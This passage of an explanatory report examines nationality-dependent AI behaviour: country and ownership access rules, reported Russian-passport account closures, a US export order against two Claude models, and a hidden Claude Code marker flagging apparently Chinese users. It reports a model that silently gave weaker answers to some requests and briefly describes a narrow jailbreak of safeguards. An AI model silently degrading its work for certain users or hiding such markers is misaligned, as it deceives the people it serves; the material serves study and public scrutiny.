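# Nationality-dependent performance and selective refusal in deployed AI agents

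## What nationality-dependent behaviour is and where it arises

An AI system shows nationality-dependent behaviour when it works less well for some people, refuses their requests more often or denies them access because of the country they come from. Some of these differences are deliberate and public, as when a company does not sell its product in a given country. Others arise in training, and the company that trained the model may not know about them. The subject now extends to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a control interface. Most of the evidence still comes from single questions that researchers put to chat models, and there is little on agents doing long tasks.

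The provider is the company that develops a model or serves it to others. The operator is the organisation that builds the model into its service or plant and sets its instructions. The user is the person or program whose request the model answers. A water utility that buys an agent for its engineers is an operator, and the engineers are users.

In a hypothetical case, two water utilities, one in Ohio and one in Jordan, ask the same agent to go through three months of logs from a pumping station, find out why one pump keeps tripping at night, and correct the maintenance plan and the script that controls the pump. The two stations have the same equipment and the same fault. In Ohio, the agent traces the trips to a worn check valve and changes the script to wait for the pressure to settle before restarting the pump. In Jordan, it recommends a general inspection and leaves the script nearly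 unchanged, though its report is as long and tidy as the one for Ohio.

### Five meanings of nationality

Even if the utility in Jordan could rule out chance and establish that nationality made the difference, it would still not know whose nationality, or in what sense. The engineer who typed the request is an Indian citizen living in Amman. She writes to the agent in English, but the comments in the control script are in Arabic. A Chinese company owns 40% of the utility. The station also supplies a camp for Syrian refugees, and the logs mention the camp by name.

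Citizenship is a legal tie to a state that a person keeps when they travel. A US export order of June 2026 covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. Under such a rule, the Indian engineer would count as foreign in both Ohio and Amman.

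Most technical signals indicate where she lives, or at least where her internet traffic appears to come from, rather than her nationality. An American on a month's assignment in Amman would produce much the same signals.

Language and nationality only partly overlap. If a model handles Arabic badly, the weakness will affect a Moroccan utility and an Arabic speaker in Michigan, but not a Jordanian who works entirely in English.

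Ownership is an attribute of the organisation, so a rule about foreign-controlled companies could cut off an engineer's access even if she has never heard of her company's Chinese shareholder.

The camp named in the logs is yet another kind of cue, because nothing certain can be inferred from it about the user. An engineer in Ohio working on the same station under a remote contract would bring the same name into the task. If the name alone changes the agent's work, the cause is a country or group that the task merely mentions.

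Findings about one of these, and remedies for it, do not carry over to the rest. For example, translating the script's comments into English would help if language were the cause, but not if the shareholding were.

### No access, refusal and degradation

The most extreme outcome is that a user cannot use the model at all. Before the model answers, an access rule decides who may use it. An access rule may also cover only a single feature. For example, ChatGPT can look for restaurant tables, but OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* lists reservations through the booking service Resy only for the United States and through Yelp only for the United States and Canada, while OpenTable works globally.

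A refusal is a response that declines the request and gives no useful part of what was asked. Degradation is a response that attempts the task but is worse than the one another user would get. If an agent analyses the logs and writes the plan but declines to touch the control script, the utility has still received something useful, so the case counts as degradation. Fallback, or handing a request to a weaker model, is normally degradation too. Degradation is silent when nobody tells the user about it.

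Degradation is the hardest of these outcomes to notice. A person without access gets an error message or finds a button missing, and a person who is refused sees the refusal and can rephrase, complain or try a competitor. A degraded answer looks like any other answer, and the engineer in Amman could recognise it only by comparing it with the answer given in Ohio, which she does not have. Even if she had both, she could conclude little from one pair, because a model can answer the same request differently on different runs. People also tend to give an agent work that they have no time to do themselves, so they have little time to check it. The mistake may also happen long before its effect appears. For example, if the agent fails to open a log file at its sixth step, the result may be a line missing from a maintenance plan forty steps later.

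### From the user's machine to the answer

The request starts in the client software, which is the app, web page or command-line program on the engineer's own machine. This software sends more than she typed. For example, DuckDuckGo says that its chat service Duck.ai, which passes messages on to models from several companies, also sends them the date, the user's time zone and a preferred system of units, which it chooses from a rough guess at the user's region. Client software can also affect which model is used. Anthropic's *Environment variables* describes user-side settings for Claude Code, its programming agent, that control which model is selected, how requests are routed and which features are on. Two people who type the same words can therefore send a provider different requests.

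The provider's servers next check whose account is making the request and whether an access rule excludes it. A provider can look at a billing address, a phone number, a payment card or the country of the connection, but citizenship is much harder to establish. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* recounts that when the June order arrived, Anthropic announced it could not feasibly block only foreign persons at short notice. The check may also concern the wrong party, because a program that calls a model through an API (a connection that lets one piece of software use another) presents the operator's account, and the provider may not be able to see who is using the program. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a commentary for companies, makes this point about internal tools and autonomous agents that forward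 requests to a restricted model.

The provider's filters and routing then determine whether the request goes through and which model receives it. A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that examines requests or answers and blocks those that look dangerous. It can have a large effect even when the underlying model stays the same. Mondaq notes, for example, that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, with certain safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. Nationality could affect filtering by design, if the filter takes location into account, or by accident. A filter tuned mostly on English text might block harmless Arabic requests more often, and a script that starts and stops municipal pumps looks like something an attacker might want.

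The system prompt is the block of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The operator usually writes it, and a line such as "you assist the engineers of a Jordanian water authority" gives the model the country from the start. But operators do not always control the whole prompt. When the programmer Simon Willison asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for the date through the API, it answered correctly, although he had not supplied the date. He then added a system prompt instructing it to speak French, and it gave the correct date in French. Willison (2025) concluded that a hidden prompt was supplying the date alongside his own. Another person extracted part of the hidden text, which included a setting for how wordy the final answer should be. Neither the date nor the wordiness setting concerns nationality, but a provider could add a country to the hidden prompt, or vary the wordiness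 by country, and the operator would not see it directly.

The remaining source is the model's trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusted and that turn incoming text into an answer. Differences can arise here without any rule or instruction. Francisco Kerche, Matthew Zook and Mark Graham put more than 20 million queries to ChatGPT, such as which country is safer or where people are smarter, and found that the answers systematically favoured wealthier, Western regions. They trace the pattern to training data that is richer for places with extensive English-language coverage, and they regard it as a structural feature of such models that developers cannot simply correct, according to the University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026). The study used single questions about places, so it shows how unevenly the parameters represent the world,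 but it does not show whether a model also serves people who live in the less favoured places less well.

Alignment training, a later stage that teaches a model to be helpful and avoid harm, may also contribute to nationality-dependent behaviour. Researchers at MIT put a short biography of an imaginary user before each test question and compared the answers. Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking* quotes one of them, Jad Kabbara, suggesting that alignment training might reward a model for withholding information from certain users to avoid misinforming them. The comparison of answers cannot by itself settle whether this hypothesis is correct.

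Not every request passes through all of these places. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run it on their own machines. A utility that does so writes its own system prompt and is not subject to a provider's account checks, filters or routing, but any nationality-dependent behaviour trained into the parameters remains.

### The cues an agent can meet

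Apart from a blanket rule, a difference can arise only if something in the system carries information about the country. A nationality cue is anything that tells or suggests to a system which country a user or operator belongs to. An agent may meet any of the following:

- A user profile or stored memory. ChatGPT can draw on details that users have asked it to keep and on their past chats, as OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains. Switching memory off does not end every use of context, since OpenAI exempts limited safety and security uses in rare, high-risk situations.
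- The system prompt, which may name the operator, its country or the regulator it answers to.
- Language and phrasing. This includes spelling, units, forms of address and the traces that a first language leaves in a second.
- The time zone of the machine.
- The network address. OpenAI may use it to estimate a user's country, state or city, and warns that a VPN, a service that sends traffic through another location, can throw the estimate off.
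- Documents and file names: a letterhead, a tax number, a folder named after a ministry.

These signals vary considerably in what they reveal about a user's nationality. A time zone covers many countries, and a network address indicates the user's location but not their nationality. Phrasing may point to a country where the user grew up but which they left twenty years ago.

Several cues together can also reveal a country that the text never names. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) concluded that language models could infer personal attributes from text at a scale previously out of reach, and that neither anonymising the text nor the models' alignment training gave effective protection. In an example from *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), someone complains about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, the crowd at the Mall before Maghrib (the sunset prayer) and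 paying 28 for karak (a spiced tea) and snacks. The roundabout and the Mall suggest the Gulf region, and the Industrial Area, the price and the karak together point to Qatar.

Some of this research separates two of the meanings that were confused in the pumping station case. The prompt that *GraphProfiler* (2026) uses to extract attributes has one item for current residence and another for place of birth, hometown or origin. A sample text in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) shows why the distinction matters. The writer misses Sunday breakfasts with their parents in Ankara and adds that Istanbul is great, and the correct labels are Ankara for birthplace and Istanbul for residence. Neither label establishes citizenship, though a system that relies on such clues might well treat them as if they did.

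Deleting the word "Jordan" from the utility's instructions would therefore do little to hide the country. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes that tools that help users remove explicit disclosures, such as city names, are not very effective against implicit ones, such as a distinctive landmark. The pump logs would still contain street names, prices in dinars and a shift rota with the weekend on Friday and Saturday.

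These studies give a model texts and usually ask it explicitly to work out who wrote them. The *GraphProfiler* prompt also tells the model not to guess from stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" when the text gives no support. The studies show that a model can name the author's country when asked, so the information is available to it, which is a precondition for nationality-dependent behaviour. They do not show that a model infers the country while doing a task such as repairing a pump script, or that its work changes as a result.

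### Why an agent takes in more than a chatbot

A simple chatbot works from the user's message, the system prompt and perhaps some stored memory. An agent also retrieves material itself. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) lists documents, emails, databases and web pages among agents' inputs, and adds that some agents keep a memory between sessions.

Claude Code is a well-documented example. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, when someone starts it in a folder, it gains access to the files in that folder and its subfolders, any command the user could run in the terminal, and the project's recent change history. It also loads notes it saved in earlier sessions and can reach any outside services the user has connected. Anthropic contrasts this with coding assistants that work only from the open file. An assistant of that kind would get only the Amman engineer's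 control script, with some Arabic comments. The agent can also reach her colleagues' names and email addresses in the change history, the contracts folder, and the correspondence with the Chinese shareholder, most of which is irrelevant to a check valve.

Outside services also introduce differences. When ChatGPT searches the web, it may pass the user's general location to other search companies and rewrite the query using saved memories. OpenAI gives the example of a vegan in San Francisco whose request for nearby restaurants becomes a search for vegan restaurants in that city. This is harmless and usually welcome, but an agent that looks up a spare part or a safety notice in this way may get different search results in Amman and in Ohio, and its later steps will build on those results.

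The gap between groups can also grow with the number of steps in a task. One of Claude Code's modes uses a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to review most actions in the background and block the risky ones. If such a filter wrongly blocked, to use invented figures, 1% of actions in English-language projects and 2% in Arabic ones, hardly anyone would notice the difference over a single action. Over fifty actions, if each were blocked independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrongful block would be about 39% in English and 64% in Arabic. A blocked action doesn't always make the task fail, because the agent can often find another way, but a test with single questions would give a poor idea of the gap.

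There is little direct evidence that agents act on background information of this kind, and the closest example concerns wealth. Researchers at Cisco Foundation AI and Carnegie Mellon University ran 325,000 experiments with 13 models, giving shopping agents fictional user profiles that included financial details. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights that cost on average $198 more to wealthy profiles than to low-income ones, and that this can happen even when the user asks for the cheapest flight. A profile can thus change what an agent recommends even when the request gives it no reason to. Because the experiment was about wealth, it does not show whether a country in the profile would have the same effect.

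### Intended and unintended, disclosed and undisclosed

A difference is intended if the company responsible wanted it, and disclosed if the people it affects can learn of it from the company. The availability of restaurant bookings only in certain countries is both intended and disclosed. So is Duck.ai's choice of units, which DuckDuckGo explains on its help pages and which few people would object to.

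Companies also introduce deliberate differences without disclosing them. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reports that from April 2026 Claude Code checked for signs that a user was in China and marked the system prompt accordingly, which the release notes did not mention. Such a marker lets the provider treat a request differently, though it does not itself make the answer worse.

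A company may be unable to disclose unintended differences because it has never looked for them. Someone has to measure them first. A provider might test its model in forty languages and report the ones in which it performs poorly, or outsiders might do the measuring, as Kerche and his co-authors did when they studied how ChatGPT represents the world.

Intended and unintended behaviour can be hard to separate. A provider that sets up a filter against attacks on infrastructure probably does not intend it to block more maintenance work in Jordan than in Ohio. But if the provider learns that this is happening and leaves the filter unchanged, the effect is harder to call unintended. Kabbara's hypothesis is similar, in that a wish to avoid misinforming people results in a model that tells some of them less.

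Whether the provider intended or disclosed the difference doesn't change its effect on the pump, but it does change what the engineer in Amman can do about it. If the provider discloses a restriction, she can read about it before the utility signs the contract and plan around it. If the difference is intended but undisclosed, the provider may not answer candidly when she asks. If it is unintended, the provider may honestly say it doesn't know of one.

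## Access rules based on country, ownership and nationality

Providers publish most of their access rules, so a utility can usually check whether a provider serves its country before signing a contract. The rules apply equally to agents and chat models. The evidence about them consists of policies, legal commentary, news reports and users' complaints, and includes no experiments. It shows clearly what the rules are, but much less clearly how companies apply them to a particular person.

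### Country lists

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the countries they serve and exclude all others. OpenAI warns in *Supported countries and territories* that it may block or suspend the account of anyone who uses or offers its services elsewhere. An operator such as a Polish software company that builds an OpenAI model into a maintenance tool would therefore risk its own account by selling the tool to a waterworks in Belarus. OpenAI also states on its help pages that it publishes no separate list of unsupported countries, so an excluded customer gets no reason.

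Anthropic and OpenAI exclude mostly the same countries. 72news.ru's *Создатель нейросети Claude запретил доступ компаниям из России* (2026), a Russian report on Anthropic's November rules, names eleven countries that Anthropic does not support: Russia, Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba, Venezuela, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen. OpenAI's list of supported countries also omits the first eight but includes Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen. Both companies are American and subject to the same export and sanctions law, so the law alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

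OpenAI's list also treats parts of some states separately. It includes Taiwan but not Hong Kong, and it includes Ukraine "with certain exceptions". OpenAI does not name the exceptions there, though US sanctions apply to Crimea and to the Russian-held areas of Donetsk and Luhansk.

A company can leave a country off its list of supported countries for reasons unrelated to sanctions or hostility. In 2023, Anthropic opened Claude to users in 95 countries, but not in Canada. Google's chatbot at the time, Bard, was also unavailable there, although ChatGPT was available, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries but still no Canada*. A country's absence from the list therefore shows that the company does not serve it, but establishing why requires other evidence.

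A provider with a country list also has to decide what counts as being in a country. Anthropic's 2025 help page *I am outside of Claude.ai's supported locations* limited paid plans to people physically located in a supported place and required a phone number from a supported place to log in. Neither condition depended on citizenship. A Russian living in New Zealand with a local phone number would have met both, while an American on assignment in Moscow would not have qualified for a paid plan.

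### Anthropic's rules on registration, ownership and control

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to cover ownership as well as location, after finding that companies from unsupported regions were still using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) excludes organisations whose ownership subjects them to control from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. In TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns*, Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who has worked on AI and at international firms in China, called it the first formal public ban of this kind by a major US AI company.

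The 50% figure is only one example of control. A Chinese company owns 40% of the utility in Amman, which is below the threshold, but the utility could still be excluded if its shareholders' agreement let that company appoint the management. Anthropic's announcement also does not explain how to calculate a stake held "indirectly". If a Chinese company owned 60% of a holding company in Dubai, which in turn owned 60% of the utility, multiplying the stakes would give 36%, which is below the threshold. However, the Chinese company would control the holding company, which would control the utility. The announcement's general wording about control suggests that the utility would lose access.

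On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced new versions of its rules, to take effect on 12 November. According to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes were meant to clarify existing rules, and one concerned the Supported Regions Policy, which contains the country list. This policy bars people in unsupported regions from using Claude. It also bars entities that are incorporated or headquartered in those regions, or that are majority-owned or controlled by people or organisations there. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) and Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* both give these four tests for entities.

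An employee's access can depend more on where their employer is registered than on where they work. Companies registered in Russia are barred from using Claude, and so are their staff in supported countries, according to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026). If two programmers of the same nationality shared an office in Belgrade, only the one whose employer is registered in Moscow would be excluded. It is less clear whether that programmer could keep a private account for use at home. The rule exists because a state can put pressure on the company, and that reason would not obviously apply to a private account.

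Russian channels and news sites reported all this on 11 November as a new ban. Meduza, an exiled Russian news outlet, compared the policy page with its 12 May 2026 version, found the two identical, and concluded that nothing had changed. Anthropic had described the update as a clarification. However, the rules appear broader than the September 2025 announcement, which gave companies as its example of a majority owner. The later descriptions also mention people, so a Berlin firm owned by a private investor in Moscow is now clearly excluded.

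It is harder to tell whose ownership counts, because the reports paraphrase the clause differently. EconoTimes refers to people in unsupported regions, Meduza to people from those regions, and 72news.ru to their citizens. For example, a Berlin company wholly owned by a Russian citizen who moved there ten years ago could use Claude if the clause covers people in Russia, but not if it covers Russian citizens, which would make citizenship part of the ownership test. The first reading fits better with the rest of the policy, which is about places.

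The restrictions cover Anthropic's agents as well as its chat service. 72news.ru lists the website, Claude Code, the office agent Cowork, the API, and access through cloud platforms and resellers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* also require business customers and their users to comply with the policy, so an operator that puts Claude into its own product has to consider where its users are, even if Anthropic has no direct contact with them.

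From 20 November 2026, OpenAI addresses the problem of users it cannot see by reviewing the outside platforms that connect people directly to its models. These include routers, which choose a model for each request. The platforms must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations, EconoTimes reports. Unlike Anthropic's ownership rule, which concerns the customer's shareholders, the review concerns the platform's conduct.

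### Identity checks and the Russian passport complaints

In late October 2026, people complained on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had closed their Claude accounts immediately after they showed a Russian passport. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected several of the complaints. The most detailed came from a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, which is on Anthropic's list of supported countries. He used Claude for work and private projects, and said he lost his account without an explanation after uploading his passport. Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days earlier, he said. People with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia described similar experiences.

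Anthropic has confirmed that it checks identities but has not commented on these complaints. It began introducing the checks in April 2026 and applies them only to some users. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that Anthropic may ask for identification for access to certain capabilities, or as part of security, safety and compliance checks. An outside company, Persona, collects a photograph of a passport, driving licence or identity card and sometimes a live selfie. Anthropic can review the records when a user appeals.

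The published rules do not exclude a Russian citizen in New Zealand. Meduza notes that Anthropic's regional policy does not mention restrictions by nationality or citizenship. If the company did close the account because of the passport, it applied an unpublished rule. Tech Times UK found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone caused any of the closures.

The timing is suggestive, but other explanations fit it too. Anthropic does not check everyone, so the people it asked may already have attracted its attention. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that a check can follow access from an unsupported region or unauthorised resale of Claude. A Russian who lives in Tbilisi is more likely than a Georgian neighbour to have opened Claude on a visit to Moscow, or to work for a company registered there. Anthropic might then have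 closed the account whichever passport its owner had shown. The complaints are also a biased sample, since someone whose Russian passport passes the check has little reason to write about it.

One of the users in Georgia published a letter, apparently from Anthropic's security team, that partly supports this second explanation. It mentions many signals that broke the Usage Policy and a review by staff. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) is mainly about what people do with Claude, while the country rules are in the Supported Regions Policy. If the letter was worded for this case, it suggests that the user's passport was not the reason for the closure. But the company may send the same text after every closure, and nobody outside the company has established that the letter is authentic.

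According to users cited by Meduza, the closures also affected Russians who live abroad but have no residence permit in another country. The man in New Zealand had a visa but no permanent residence. Anthropic may therefore be treating a passport as evidence of where someone lives when it has nothing stronger. This would formally be a test of location, as the policy provides, but in practice it would exclude people because of their citizenship. Anthropic has not explained its procedure, so this is a guess.

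Reports about Chinese passports are mixed. One subscriber reported losing access after a review had accepted the passport. Another passed a check on 31 October, was checked again on 12 November and then lost the account. Others showed Chinese passports and continued to use Claude. These outcomes suggest that Anthropic does not automatically ban everyone with a Chinese passport, or at least not consistently, but the passport may still be one signal among several.

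The number of people affected is unknown. As of 12 November, Anthropic had released no total for identity checks or the closures that followed, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, but this figure covers every kind of violation and ends before the checks began. Measuring the effect of nationality would require comparing the closure rates of Russian, Chinese and other passport holders whose accounts had otherwise raised the same signals, and only Anthropic has that data.

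### The US order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. A US official confirmed that the export control directive came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known use of US export controls, on national security grounds, against a specific frontier model.

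The order treated nationals of allied and adversary countries alike. It applied to a British engineer in Ohio and to a Chinese engineer in Shanghai. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company had to withdraw the models from them.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* makes clear that the directive did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic still disabled both models for all customers that day because it could not separate Americans from other users. ICT Business' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models* reports that complying in any other way would have required Anthropic to verify every user's nationality. Anthropic's identity checks were two months old and reached only some users, and for a business customer it would also have needed each employee's nationality. Its other models, including Claude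 Opus 4.8, stayed available to everyone.

What is known of the government's reasons comes mainly from Anthropic. In its letter, the government cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions and a more limited release. Anyone who got past Fable 5's safeguards might therefore gain abilities that Anthropic had kept from the general public, especially for finding weaknesses in software. On this view, even a partial bypass is a matter for the government if hundreds of millions of people have access to the model.

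Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and the results minor. The technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few small vulnerabilities that were already known, and other public models found them without a bypass. The government had so far given Anthropic only verbal evidence.

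Anthropic also said that before the launch, its own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a broad range of forbidden abilities. It does not believe that any provider can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so it tries to make bypasses limited or expensive and monitors for them, keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days for that purpose. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, no frontier provider could release new models.

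Both positions depend on facts that outsiders cannot check. The government published no technical case, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the finding. Anthropic's claim that other models could do the same is at least testable in principle, and if it is right, the order did little to make that capability less available.

The order is also poorly suited to its apparent purpose. A jailbreak works equally well for an American, so if Anthropic had been able to block only foreigners, malicious US citizens would have kept access to the flawed model. A defender of the order could answer that foreign intelligence services were the greater worry. The focus on foreigners also has a legal explanation, since export controls concern transfers to foreigners and give the Commerce Department no general power to recall an unsafe product in the US.

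Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and promised to restore access as soon as possible, but gave no date or conditions. Americans could in principle have regained access once Anthropic could reliably verify citizenship, while foreigners needed the government to withdraw the order, narrow it or permit exceptions. In the meantime, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every tool that called the two models, send the work to another model where their own rules allowed it, and record when access stopped and what replaced it. The consequences were larger for services that depended on the models and had no substitute.

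### Export controls, sanctions and discrimination law

Export controls usually apply to things that cross a border, but the US rule on "deemed exports" extends them to disclosures inside the country. The Export Administration Regulations treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country. If an American chip company shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer in its Ohio office, it may need a licence, as if it had sent the design to India. For a person with several citizenships, the regulations use the most recent citizenship or permanent residence.

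The ordinary rule is narrower than the June order in two respects. First, whether a company needs a licence depends on the technology and the recipient's country, so it may need one to share a technology with a Chinese employee but not with a Canadian one. The order made no such distinction. Second, the regulations do not count US permanent residents, or people with refugee status or asylum, as foreign persons. Anthropic's account of the order uses the phrase "any foreign national", which could include permanent residents, and does not mention an exemption.

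It is also unclear how the rule applies to a model that runs on the provider's servers. Lawmakers had blueprints and source code in mind. A person who uses Fable 5 through an API receives its answers but not its trained parameters, so the provider arguably releases no controlled technology unless an answer contains some. The June order instead controlled access to the model, and Greenberg Traurig likewise writes of the "export of the service via API calls". On that approach, a US company may be making a deemed export when its internal agent forwards a foreign employee's request to a restricted model, even if the employee does not know which model is answering.

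The US Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions, which include broad embargoes on countries such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea, and lists of people and organisations that Americans may not do business with. For most of these programmes, a person's place of residence and links to a listed party matter more than their nationality. If sanctioned parties together own 50% or more of a company, sanctions also apply to that company, even if it is not listed.

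Anthropic's threshold resembles OFAC's but differs in scope. OFAC's rule covers a joint venture in which a sanctioned party holds exactly half, while Anthropic's threshold starts above half. However, Anthropic also excludes companies under foreign control without a majority stake, and owners who are not under sanctions. The United States has no general embargo on China, so a provider that refuses all Chinese-owned companies goes well beyond what sanctions require.

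Discrimination law, by contrast, restricts distinctions by nationality, and in the United States it is strictest for employers. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids them to discriminate by national origin. The Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973) that this ban does not by itself cover citizenship, although a citizenship requirement can be unlawful if it is used to disguise discrimination by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act separately forbids discrimination by citizenship status in hiring and firing. It protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents, but not people on temporary work visas. It allows exceptions where another law or a government contract requires the distinction.

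An employer can break the law by applying export controls too broadly in hiring. In 2023 General Motors settled a case in which the Justice Department accused it of combining its export checks with its hiring procedure and demanding foreign passports from permanent residents. After an order like the one of June 2026, a company may have to deny a foreign employee access to a model. If it then stops hiring permanent residents for that employee's team, it is likely to face a separate legal problem over its hiring.

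Customers have less uniform protection. Section 1981, a US federal law, gives everyone in the country the same right to make contracts, but courts have disagreed about whether it stops a private business from turning away non-citizens. The British Equality Act of 2010 explicitly includes nationality in its definition of race and applies to companies that provide services to the public. The European Union's directive on racial equality also covers services, but not differences in treatment based on nationality.

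The Russian subscriber in New Zealand might have an argument under that country's Human Rights Act 1993 if Anthropic closed his account only because of his passport. The act covers the supply of services and counts nationality and citizenship as part of national origin. He would have to show that his passport was the reason and that the act binds an American company serving him over the internet. A rule based on location avoids most of this legal risk because it treats a Russian and a New Zealander in Auckland alike, which may be one reason providers prefer such rules.

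### The case for and against such rules

Anthropic justifies its ownership rule mainly by arguing that a company cannot always refuse its government. Firms controlled by authoritarian states may be legally required to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and Anthropic argues that this holds wherever they operate and whatever their employees want. Such a firm's subsidiary in Singapore could use Claude to build a service that eventually helps a foreign military. Because the legal duty falls on the company, the policy considers the company's nationality rather than its employees'.

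The objection is that the rule covers many companies with nothing of military interest to offer. For example, a Chinese-owned chain of dental clinics in Portugal loses access, as does a Chinese-owned drone maker. Anthropic could reply that it cannot investigate every customer's links, and that harmless companies can later come under pressure. That is a reasonable defence of a simple rule, but it supports having a process for exceptions at least as well as it supports a total ban. Under such a process, the dental clinics could show what they use the model for.

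Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, gives providers a more specific reason to restrict access. A rival could ask Claude millions of questions and use the answers to improve its own system, saving part of the cost of research. Anthropic fears that companies from unsupported regions would do this and then compete with American and allied firms. But this argument concerns AI developers and does little to justify excluding a water utility. It also mixes security and commercial interests, since a provider has reason to dislike distillation by any competitor, including an American one.

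Critics can also point out that a ban can send excluded customers, and with them revenue and experience, to the rivals it is meant to hold back. Within hours of the announcement in September 2025, the Chinese company Zhipu offered Claude's customers a kit for moving to its own model, GLM-4.5, with 20 million free tokens (the units of text by which providers charge), according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. Alibaba had courted developers in the same way after OpenAI restricted access from China.

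Cook thought this effect would be modest, because US providers already faced barriers in China and many of the companies concerned had chosen Chinese models anyway. That also weakens the case for the rule, since it would offer little protection if it changed little for these companies. Anthropic nevertheless accepted the rule's cost, which one of its executives told the Financial Times would be in the low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. This figure suggests that a considerable number of companies had been using Claude through foreign subsidiaries. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* also cites the newspaper on the growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore that serve to obtain US technology.

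Compliance with sanctions is the strongest argument where it applies, because the provider has no choice. An American company that considers an embargo on Iran unfair to Iranian hospitals still cannot serve them unless the law contains an exemption or the government grants a licence. However, the argument does not apply to every excluded country. OpenAI serves Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen under the same US law, so a provider that leaves them out probably has no legal duty to exclude the entire country. It may have other good reasons, such as the cost of checking customers against sanctions lists in a small market.

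Rules about individual citizenship are harder to defend than rules about companies. Citizenship is weak evidence of what a person will do with a model, although a passport is easy to check and, unlike a network address, does not change when someone travels. The Russian in New Zealand may have left because he opposes his government, and an American citizen may work for a foreign intelligence service. Where a state can compel its citizens abroad, for example by threatening their relatives, citizenship is some evidence of risk. For an ordinary subscriber who writes software in Auckland, that risk seems small compared with the certain loss of a tool he works with.

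In objecting to the June order, Anthropic argued that the government should block a model only through a legal process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. The users who lost their accounts in October similarly complain that Anthropic gave them no specific reason, and at least one appealed without success. A provider can argue that detailed reasons would teach dishonest users which signals to avoid. That justifies keeping the signals secret, but Anthropic could still state publicly whether someone can lose an account because of a passport from an unsupported country, and what other evidence of residence it accepts.

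## Hidden user markers and deliberately weakened answers

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code secretly marked some requests that appeared to come from China. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model that deliberately gave weaker answers to certain requests without telling the user. A provider could combine the two techniques to give people from one country worse service without their knowledge, but no evidence shows that Anthropic did so. Outsiders' knowledge of both cases comes from program code and company statements. The evidence on unofficial resellers, who serve many of the people that providers exclude, comes mostly from single test questions.

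### The marker in Claude Code

Claude Code normally sends its requests to Anthropic's server, but users can enter the address of a different one. Some companies do this to pass all their employees' requests through an internal gateway. Customers of unofficial resellers do it because they have to connect to the reseller's server.

The marker became active only when someone had entered such an address. In *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, a developer who goes by Thereallo reconstructed the code from a late June version. The code checked whether the machine's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi, both in mainland China. It also compared the server's name with eleven keywords that refer to Chinese AI laboratories and their services, such as "deepseek" and "zhipu", and with a longer list of domains. This list included Chinese companies such as Baidu and JD.com, many resellers,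 and the entry "cn", which matched any server address ending in .cn.

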